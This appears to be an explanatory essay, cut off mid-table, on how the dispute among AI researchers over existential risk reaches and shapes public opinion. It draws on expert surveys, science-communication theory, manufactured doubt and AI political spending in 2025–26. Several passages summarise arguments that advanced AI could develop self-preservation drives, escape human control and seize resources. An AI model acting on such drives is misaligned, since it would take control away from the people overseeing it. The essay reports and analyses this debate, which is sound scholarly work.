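# How disputes among AI researchers reach the public and shape opinion on advanced AI

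## What AI researchers disagree about, and how a scientific dispute reaches the public

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. They have never agreed on how far the field can go, and since about 2023 their disagreement over whether anyone can safely build advanced AI has become a public matter. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed human experts across most intellectual work, also called human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Some of the field's most decorated scientists warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Others of equal standing think the warning is groundless, and still others think it draws attention away from damage that AI already does. Newspapers, pollsters and politicians have taken up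 the argument, so people with no training in the subject now hold opinions on it. Public opinion researchers can study where those opinions come from and compare this dispute with older ones over nuclear power and biotechnology.

### The positions

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the work behind modern AI and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) counts both among the prominent researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, go much further. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers cannot choose what goals an AI system ends up with, because they train it instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They think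 a superhuman system with even slightly wrong goals would take the resources people need to live, and that nobody would get a second try. They want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI everywhere.

According to Field, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, believes the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is effectively zero. LeCun has long held that language models, which learn to predict text, lack a working model of the physical world, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects engineers to build later systems around goals and limits that the engineers choose.

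In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually rather than suddenly. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which were powerful but slow to change the economy because organisations take decades to rearrange themselves around a new tool. They think this delay leaves time for ordinary regulation. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru focus on present harm. In a 2021 paper with two colleagues, they called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without grasping what the words mean. They also described the models' energy use, the bias in their training text and the harm to people with little say in the matter. Both have since called talk of extinction a distraction from what companies do now.

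The dispute combines three separate questions: whether advanced AI is near, whether people could control it, and whether either of those questions deserves the attention it gets. A researcher can answer them in any combination. For example, one may well think advanced AI is close and also easy to control.

Prominent researchers still disagreed widely in 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cited LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as examples of views ranging from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. But several researchers closer to the work now sounded more urgent. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of the companies building the most capable models, said that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. In September Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems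 act as their designers intend, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These people chose to speak publicly, so their statements don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

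### How divided the field is

Katja Grace leads the best-known survey of AI researchers' opinions, which the research group AI Impacts runs repeatedly. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The pooled forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked a smaller group when machines could do every job better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% in 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the difference between the questions. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for it.

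A subtler change of wording also affected the answers. Some respondents had to name the year by which the task version would have a given chance of coming true, and their 50% point was 17 years away. Others had to estimate the chance of it coming true by a given year, and their 50% point was 34 years away.

Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who got this version of the question. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave much higher estimates. Depending on which of three versions of the question they got, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk above 10%. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from such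 AI were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents about other people's fears, and 55% attributed those fears "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. The team also found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but this does not show whether people with strong views on the risk were more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting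 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and kept 4,260 replies for analysis. To avoid suggesting an answer, they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and the team coded another 4% under alignment and control. They present these results as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

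The survey corrects Grace's less than the paper suggests, because it measured what troubles people most, while Grace's extinction question measured what they think possible. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% can consistently name disinformation, which is already here, as the main worry. Grace's respondents did something similar. When asked to rate eleven scenarios, they put the spread of false information first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

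To find the reasons for the disagreement, Field sent 1,090 people a list of statements to accept or reject. The 111 who replied tended to fall into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" held that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving one, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many respondents held views from both clusters. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

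Field also found that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with the safety literature. About 63% of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. Field concludes from this that advocates of AI safety should begin by teaching the concepts. That may be right, but worried people also read more about what worries them, and a single survey cannot show whether the worry or the reading came first. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship to which Field belonged.

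The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, collected in April and May of that year from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed,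 the testing organisation METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours.

A few weeks later, the institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasting Major Risks from AI (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Much of the disagreement about danger is therefore about how fast AI will progress.

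Researchers' opinion on what to do may have shifted. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower one while 39% chose a faster one. The two questions differ too much for the change to be read as a measured trend. There is expert consensus, or wide agreement among specialists, that society should give AI safety research more priority, which 70% of the 2023 respondents wanted, but there is no consensus on the chance of catastrophe.

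### From the specialist paper to the front page

Many scientific disagreements stay within the field or reach only a small circle of specialists and interest groups. According to the National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), those that reach the wider public tend to have wide consequences for society or affect people's own lives. Officials, companies, journalists, celebrities and campaigners then join in, many of them with strong opinions on whether the science can be used to assess the risk at all.

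A scientific idea ordinarily reaches the public in stages. Researchers first publish it in a specialist journal, for readers who can check the method. If it survives, it moves to journals and meetings shared by several specialities. Textbook authors then present it as established knowledge and drop most of the doubts. Finally, newspapers and television report a simplified version. In *Scientists to the streets*, Castelfranchi describes an older "standard model", in which a membrane surrounds science and lets information out far more easily than in. That model dominated until the 1990s. Later "continuity" models replaced the membrane with a gradual slope from specialist to popular science.

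The Italian sociologist Massimiano Bucchi noticed that neither picture accounts for scientists who skip the stages and speak to the public directly. Bucchi (1996), in *When Scientists Turn to the Public*, calls these cases "deviation" and hypothesizes that most of them arise in a crisis, or when scientists are contesting the boundaries of science, including who is competent to judge a question. Scientists then argue in public over matters of professional authority that they would normally settle among themselves. In the cold fusion case of 1989, for example, two chemists in Utah announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop device. Many physicists learned of the claim from the news, and part of the dispute that followed was about whether chemists were competent to make it. Bucchi (1998), in *Science and the media*, adds that inaccurate reporting and public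 curiosity do not by themselves explain why scientists take this route.

AI fits the account fairly well. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic in a thread on X that warned of human extinction. One post drew 24 million views, and the story soon dominated headlines and cable news, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts. Coxon reached this audience without going through a journal or textbook. The boundary of expertise is also in dispute, and nobody has the recognised standing to settle it. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters with privileged access to the truth, and the machine-learning experts in Field's study often did not know the safety literature.

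Publicizing results before peer review is less unusual in AI than it was in chemistry in 1989, so the comparison is looser in this respect. AI researchers routinely post papers online before any reviewer has seen them, and companies announce results in blog posts and products.

### Some terms from opinion research

*Salience* is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues, regardless of which side the person takes. A voter may want AI slowed down but still choose a candidate based on food prices.

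*Agenda-setting* is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think about. If stories about AI agents breaking into computer systems lead the news for a month, more people may name AI when a pollster asks what the country's biggest problem is, even though none of them has changed their position in the debate over AI.

*Framing* means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out. A journalist can describe a break-in either as a software fault for the manufacturer to fix or as an early sign that people are losing control, and the second description makes a halt sound far more reasonable.

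The wording of poll questions has similar effects. In a 2012 American survey that the National Academies describe, half the sample saw the statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals, and 48% of them answered "true". The other half saw the same statement with "according to the theory of evolution" in front of it, and 74% answered "true". This is a *survey experiment*, in which researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, or should slow down, ranged from 55% to 77% across five polls in 2026. Differences in wording may partly explain that range.

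Survey results also depend on who answers. Pollsters draw a *probability sample* at random from the whole population, whereas anyone can join an opt-in panel. People who attended a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question Grace had asked researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend.

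Social scientists have offered four views of how a dispute like this one shapes public opinion. The first is that people follow what they believe most experts think, so visible disagreement, real or staged, can unsettle them. The second, proposed by the sociologist Allan Mazur, is that opinion depends on the amount of coverage, and that more news about a disputed technology raises opposition even when the reporting is balanced. The third is that party leaders have the most influence, because their supporters learn from them which side to take. The fourth is that people judge by their own values, whom they trust and what they have experienced, and that experts, journalists and politicians have much less influence than they think.

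## The view that the public follows the experts, and can be misled by a staged dispute

Very few people can check a climate model or judge an argument about whether engineers could control a machine smarter than themselves. The rest can rely on experts, as they do when they take a doctor's advice or drive over a bridge. According to the first of the four views, people treat scientific disputes the same way, so their opinions depend heavily on *perceived consensus*, or how much they think the experts agree.

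Following the experts is a sensible way to form an opinion. Suppose each of 101 experts has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and each decides independently. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if judges decide independently and each does better than chance, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. A lay person who sides with a large majority of experts will therefore usually do better, with much less work, than one who spends a weekend reading the papers. As *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* points out, a figure for expert agreement condenses a complex science into one simple fact, and people prefer the combined judgment of several experts to that of one.

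The independence condition is easy to break, though. Researchers who trained together, work for the same few companies and read the same forums can all make the same mistake, so agreement among a hundred of them may be no stronger evidence than agreement among a handful of independent judges.

### The gateway belief model

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his co-authors turned this idea into a causal chain called the gateway belief model. A message about scientific agreement first changes what people think scientists believe. That changes people's own beliefs and how much they worry, which then raises their support for public action. In this model, the message affects policy support only through perceived consensus, the "gateway".

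van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the chain on 1,104 Americans recruited online. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change, and answered questions about their own views. Most then saw a message about the scientific consensus, as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group did not. Everyone then answered the questions again. All the answers were on scales from 0 to 100, and the links came out as follows:

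| Link in the chain | Size |
|---|---|
| Seeing a message → perceived consensus | +12.8 points |
| One more point of perceived consensus → belief that climate change is happening | +0.12 |
| One more point of perceived consensus → belief that humans cause it | +0.15 |
| One more point of perceived consensus → worry | +0.07 |
| One more point of belief that it is happening → worry | +0.07 |
| One more point of belief that humans cause it → worry | +0.13 |
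| One more point of either belief → support for action | +0.08 |
| One more point of worry → support for action | +0.19 |

Multiplying the links together gives a rise in support for action of about half a point out of 100. Although the message greatly changed people's picture of the experts, it barely changed their politics. Van der Linden and colleagues note that participants saw a single short message, whereas a real campaign would repeat it many times through people the audience trusts.

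The first link is the most secure, because participants were randomly assigned to see a message. The later links are only correlations between changes, because nobody was randomly assigned to become more worried. They could arise, for example, if some participants guessed the study's purpose and raised every answer a little to be helpful. The result may also depend on the country. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) cites two German studies in which consensus messages improved people's estimates of scientific agreement but did not shift their wider attitudes to climate change.

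Visible disagreement should have the opposite effect to agreement, leading people to think that the question is still open and that expensive measures are premature. There need not be many dissenters. Logemann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people supported environmental policies less after reading that 80% of scientists agreed than after reading that 98% did. In one of the two experiments they reanalysed, everyone was shown the finding that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A week later, half of them also saw the Oregon petition, a discredited list of more than 31,000 American scientists who supposedly reject human-caused warming. That half then estimated the scientific consensus at 83% on average, compared with 90% for the rest.

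### Manufactured doubt

If expert dissent makes the public less concerned, anyone who profits from inaction has a reason to create it. In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies did this. In December 1953, soon after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met a public relations firm in New York. They agreed to fund their own research, publicise scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, and press journalists to give both sides. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. The companies could benefit as long as smokers thought scientists were still debating the link, even if the companies had lost the scientific argument.

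This is *manufactured doubt*, an organised effort to make experts look more divided than they are, or a finding look less certain than it is. Oreskes and Conway follow it from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change, and find some of the same people involved. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. In 1984 he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which later disputed the evidence that people were warming the planet. Seitz also wrote the letter that went out with the Oregon petition.

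Oreskes and Conway think these scientists were motivated by more than money. Several had built their careers on Cold War weapons research and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. A campaign can therefore rely largely on sincere people if someone pays to make them prominent.

Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal memos public, so there is strong evidence of what the companies intended. The evidence of how well their campaign worked is weaker, because many Americans quit smoking while it ran and nobody knows how many more would have quit without it.

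### Baum's warning about superintelligence

In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published two papers on whether something similar could happen with superintelligence. In the first, Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose, though he acknowledged that one statement can do both. Most doubt about superintelligence at the time seemed honest to Baum. The sceptics ran no advertising campaigns, and only two of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence dismissed the risks. But there were also hints of politicised scepticism. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation and funding, and some technology executives had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation.

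Baum expected a deliberate campaign to work unusually well. Scientists outside the industry established that tobacco was harmful, but many of the people who know most about AI are building it. Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, partly because earlier grand promises had ended in funding cuts, so a company could quote them without paying them. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, because superintelligence does not exist and might be catastrophic if it did. Some of the companies also own the search engines and social networks where people look for information.

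Baum worried that insiders would include many persuasive sceptics, but by the autumn of 2026 the insiders who had attracted the most attention were people like Jacob Coxon, who were warning about AI.

Baum's second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), is about remedies. Baum prefers preventing false claims to correcting them, because corrections often fail. In one classic experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They could repeat the correction but still blamed the chemicals when explaining the fire. Baum therefore suggests briefing prominent commentators, encouraging company employees to object to misleading statements, and damaging the reputations of people who make false claims. The main example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that he knew of no projects to build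 artificial general intelligence when there were dozens. Baum also wants researchers to work towards a consensus and then publicise it.

Two of these proposals conflict. Baum counts a claim as misinformation if it later proves false, even if nobody could tell when it was made, so honest people on one side of every open question are spreading misinformation. Pinker's statement was easy to check, but most claims about superintelligence are not. If researchers learn that the wrong opinion will damage their reputation, some will keep quiet, and the resulting consensus will be less independent and so a less reliable guide for everyone else.

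### The charge that the warnings are the sales pitch

Other critics think the AI industry is distorting the public's picture in the opposite direction, by promoting alarm about the technology.

One version of the charge is that the warnings are hype. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that companies raising such vast sums need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public that autumn. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but says the warnings help sell the product, "intentional or not".

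Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that the people giving the warnings are sincere, but argues that their belief justifies what the companies were going to do anyway. If the technology is so dangerous, the reasoning goes, conscientious people had better build it before someone worse does.

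The other version of this view is that the warnings are a distraction. After Coxon appeared on CNN, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI already does harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. He also defended Coxon against personal attacks. The science writer Philip Ball agrees that the warnings are a distraction, and adds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

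The usual reply to the charge that AI companies hype the danger is that the fear is older than the companies. In 1965, fifty years before OpenAI was founded, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The AI researcher David Krueger made this point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, and called the idea that the fear is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false". He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

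The warnings would also be an odd way to advertise. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing" before the share sale. Such a statement might conceivably impress customers, but regulators would presumably draw a different conclusion. In 2026, most Americans were already telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

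The motive behind a warning doesn't affect whether it is true, but it does affect how much a lay person should learn from hearing it many times, because people with the same employer or the same kind of shares are not independent witnesses. The same applies to reassurance from people who would lose money if governments slowed AI down. The distraction charge is a claim about how people divide their attention, so it doesn't depend on motives, and experimenters have tested it.

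### Who paid for what in 2025 and 2026

When Baum wrote, neither side had much money in politics. That changed in August 2025, when investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million. A super PAC is an American campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, the network copied a committee that the cryptocurrency industry had used to defeat its critics in Congress, and hired two of the people who had run it. Meta set up a separate committee for California.

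By November 2026, Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders (Koltai 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Its main opponent, Public First Action, wants stricter safeguards and had received $40 million from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its donations must not pay for election campaigns (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). However, Public First Action also finances super PACs, and the law does not require it to name its donors.

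Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors, some of them AI researchers, spent $48 million on political races in both parties. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, is backed by technology workers and raised $11.7 million.

Other published totals are larger or smaller because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and their leaders at more than $180 million, including Anthropic's money. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

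The most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. The two networks spent $21.3 million on it, about two-fifths of their primary spending. By Stan's count, Public First, which supports regulation, spent about $15 million for Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation.

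Little of this resembled the tobacco campaign. Koltai analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's money paid for one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also switched between supporting and criticising Trump to suit the audience. Advertisements like these cannot change what people believe AI researchers think, but they can show politicians how taking the wrong side might hurt them. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gives to candidates open to regulation, told Curi that he stepped in because he feared industry money would frighten politicians into silence.

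Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, tried to influence public opinion. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret and that would advertise for federal rather than state rules. In 2026 marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a WIRED investigation that Obsolete quotes. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI also called a mailing list a grassroots movement, although it had recruited most of the members through paid advertisements. Transformer notes that Public First Action also engages in spin, since it claims to be fighting "Big Tech" while its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

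The influencer campaign was about China's progress, not whether AI is dangerous, so it was not politicised scepticism in Baum's sense. Manufactured doubt in the strict sense would mean paying to make AI researchers look more divided than they are. None of these accounts describes anyone doing that, and there may have been little need to.

### The missing consensus

One objection to applying this view to AI is that the experts really do disagree. Climate campaigners could publicise the 97% figure because it was true. Baum wrote in 2018 that nobody needed to spread falsehoods about a consensus on superintelligence, because there was hardly any consensus. AI researchers still disagreed widely in 2026. A journalist who reports that Hinton and LeCun disagree is describing the field accurately, and a campaign to publicise a consensus on extinction would itself be misleading.

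Someone who holds this view can reasonably answer that people respond to the agreement they perceive, whether or not it exists. If so, honest disagreement should hold concern down just as a staged dispute would. Experts also have some real agreement on narrower points, such as giving AI safety research more priority, and the public could be told about it.

There are two further problems, and I think they are harder to answer.

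Climate scientists could answer yes or no when asked whether people are warming the planet, but AI researchers give probabilities, so their field can look alarmed or calm depending on which number a journalist picks. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% under one wording of the question and 10% under another. O'Donovan and colleagues found that very few of the researchers they questioned named existential risk as their main worry. A campaigner can quote any of these results accurately and still greatly change what the public thinks most researchers believe.

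Disagreement may also fail to reassure people when the stakes are this high. The gateway model came out of research on climate change, where doubt favours carrying on as before. Someone who hears that a fifth of climate scientists doubt human-caused warming may decide to wait for better evidence. But people who hear that engineers are split over whether a plane will crash will probably not board it, and doubt about whether anyone can control AI could just as well favour stopping.

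### What this view predicts

Suppose newspapers spend a month on a balanced argument between Hinton and LeCun. If people follow the experts, concern should fall among readers who had assumed that researchers agreed about the danger. Mazur would expect opposition to AI to rise because there was more coverage. If party leaders matter most, Democrats and Republicans should change their views only when their leaders take sides, and then in different directions. Under the gateway model, both parties' views should move in the same direction. In the 2015 climate experiment, Republicans responded more than Democrats did to the message that scientists agree, perhaps because their initial estimates of that agreement were lower. If people rely on their own values and experience, the coverage should change their views very little.

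If this view is right, polls should first show a change in the public's estimate of what share of AI researchers see a serious danger, then a smaller change in worry, and then a still smaller one in support for regulation. If worry rises while people's estimates of expert opinion stay the same, something else is causing it. If a company turned out to have paid for one side of the argument, people should discount that side and return to roughly the level of concern they had before they heard it.

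## The view that the amount of news coverage decides

The gateway model works only if people notice how many experts are on each side. In 1981 Allan Mazur proposed a simpler idea, the *quantity-of-coverage hypothesis*, which is that opposition to a disputed technology rises and falls with the amount of news about it, whether the reports are favourable, hostile or balanced.

### From fluoride to reactors

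Mazur began by studying disputes among experts, and in a 1973 article in the journal *Minerva* compared the American dispute over nuclear power with the one over fluoridated drinking water in the 1950s. Both were largely about whether small doses harm people over many years. Such questions are hard to settle because any harm may be too rare to distinguish from ordinary illness, so scientists have to extrapolate from much larger doses. Qualified people can therefore disagree for decades, and reporters can always find an expert on each side.

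Most dentists and public health officials supported fluoridation, yet American towns that put it to a vote usually rejected it. Suppose 100 townspeople have never thought about fluoride and would let the council add it to the water. A balanced article convinces 20 of them that it is safe and 20 that it is harmful, and leaves 60 unable to tell. If 40 of those 60 decide to vote no until somebody settles the matter, the balanced article has left 60 of the 100 opposed to fluoridation. The undecided have a reason to vote no, because rejecting fluoride would mean only a few extra cavities, and for all they know accepting it might poison them.

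Mazur writes that "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias". Conservative here means preferring to leave things as they are, not right-wing. For the argument to hold, readers need only remember that there was a quarrel about safety, even if they forget who said what, as most of them probably do.

Mazur checked the idea by comparing the amount of coverage with the strength of the public's reaction over the same years. But Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur measured the reaction only indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations in a given year or the number of threatening letters. People who march or send threats are a small and unusual part of the public. Large demonstrations are also news, so some of the coverage may have resulted from the opposition it was supposed to have caused.

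### Attention that comes and goes

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs had already described how the public loses interest in a problem. He called the pattern the *issue-attention cycle* and divided it into five stages. At first a problem alarms some specialists, but few other people notice it. Then dramatic events cause widespread alarm, along with confidence that the country can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage people learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, some prefer not to think about the problem and others get bored, while a newer issue takes over the news. Finally the problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", a phrase that Cahn quotes.

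Downs noted that conditions are usually worse in the first stage than when the public takes an interest, so public alarm is a poor guide to how bad a problem is.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions, not on data. To look for it in the structure of the American government, Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, generally during or just after the peak of public concern. It then declined, but not to where it had started. In the five areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards than before. An agency that politicians set up while the public was alarmed has staff, a budget and people who depend on it, so it can easily outlive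 the public's interest.

### Ripples from an accident

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader account, the *social amplification of risk*. An event, such as a leak or a scientific report, produces information about a danger. Scientists, journalists, officials and campaigners pass it on, and each of them can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People then act on the version that reaches them, for example by avoiding a product, suing its maker or demanding a new law. These reactions have harmful effects, which become news and can spread to other companies, places and technologies. Kasperson and colleagues thought that a large volume of information could amplify a risk even if the information was accurate, and that open disagreement between experts could also do this.

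In 1987, for example, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy device. The radioactive material inside contaminated 249 people, four of whom soon died. Around 112,000 people queued for radiation checks. Shoppers elsewhere avoided food from the region, causing economic harm to many people who had never been near the radiation.

In this account, unlike in Mazur's hypothesis, journalists can also make a danger seem smaller. William Freudenburg of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and colleagues studied major newspapers' coverage of 128 accidents and other hazardous events. According to *Media underplay technology hazards*, they concluded that reporters may understate the dangers of technology rather than exaggerate them. Bryce (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, examined twenty years of American news about risks and found that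 coverage of the "War on Terror" and COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks.

The framework is so flexible that it is hard to refute. Its supporters can explain any rise in concern after an event by saying that somebody amplified the risk, and any fall by saying that somebody played it down. Mazur's claim is cruder but easier to test.

### When balance misleads

*False balance* means giving two sides equal space when the experts are not equally divided. Reporters are supposed to be fair, and quoting an opponent is a quick way to look fair without judging the evidence. Readers who see one scientist on each side may conclude that the field is evenly split, which should lower their concern if the gateway model is right.

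In their 2004 paper *Balance as Bias*, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. Another 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution, as most climate scientists did. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and about 6% mainly cast doubt on it.

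Reporters also need a good story. In a follow-up study that included television, Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) found that journalists' preference for personalities, drama and novelty affected how they relied on authorities and balanced opposing views. Russell, in *Covering Controversial Science*, describes the result as a battle between "dueling experts at two extremes" that often gives minority views too much weight.

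Mazur and the Boykoffs seem to disagree about balanced reports, which make people more wary in Mazur's account and less worried in theirs. Both can be right, because doubt about climate science favours carrying on as before, while fluoridation was a change, so doubt counted against it. Many people already use AI every day. Doubt may not make them stop, but it could make them oppose a more powerful version that nobody has built.

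The accounts also differ over what happens when the news moves on:

| Account | Effect of more coverage | After coverage fades |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of coverage | Opposition rises, even if reports are balanced | Opposition falls |
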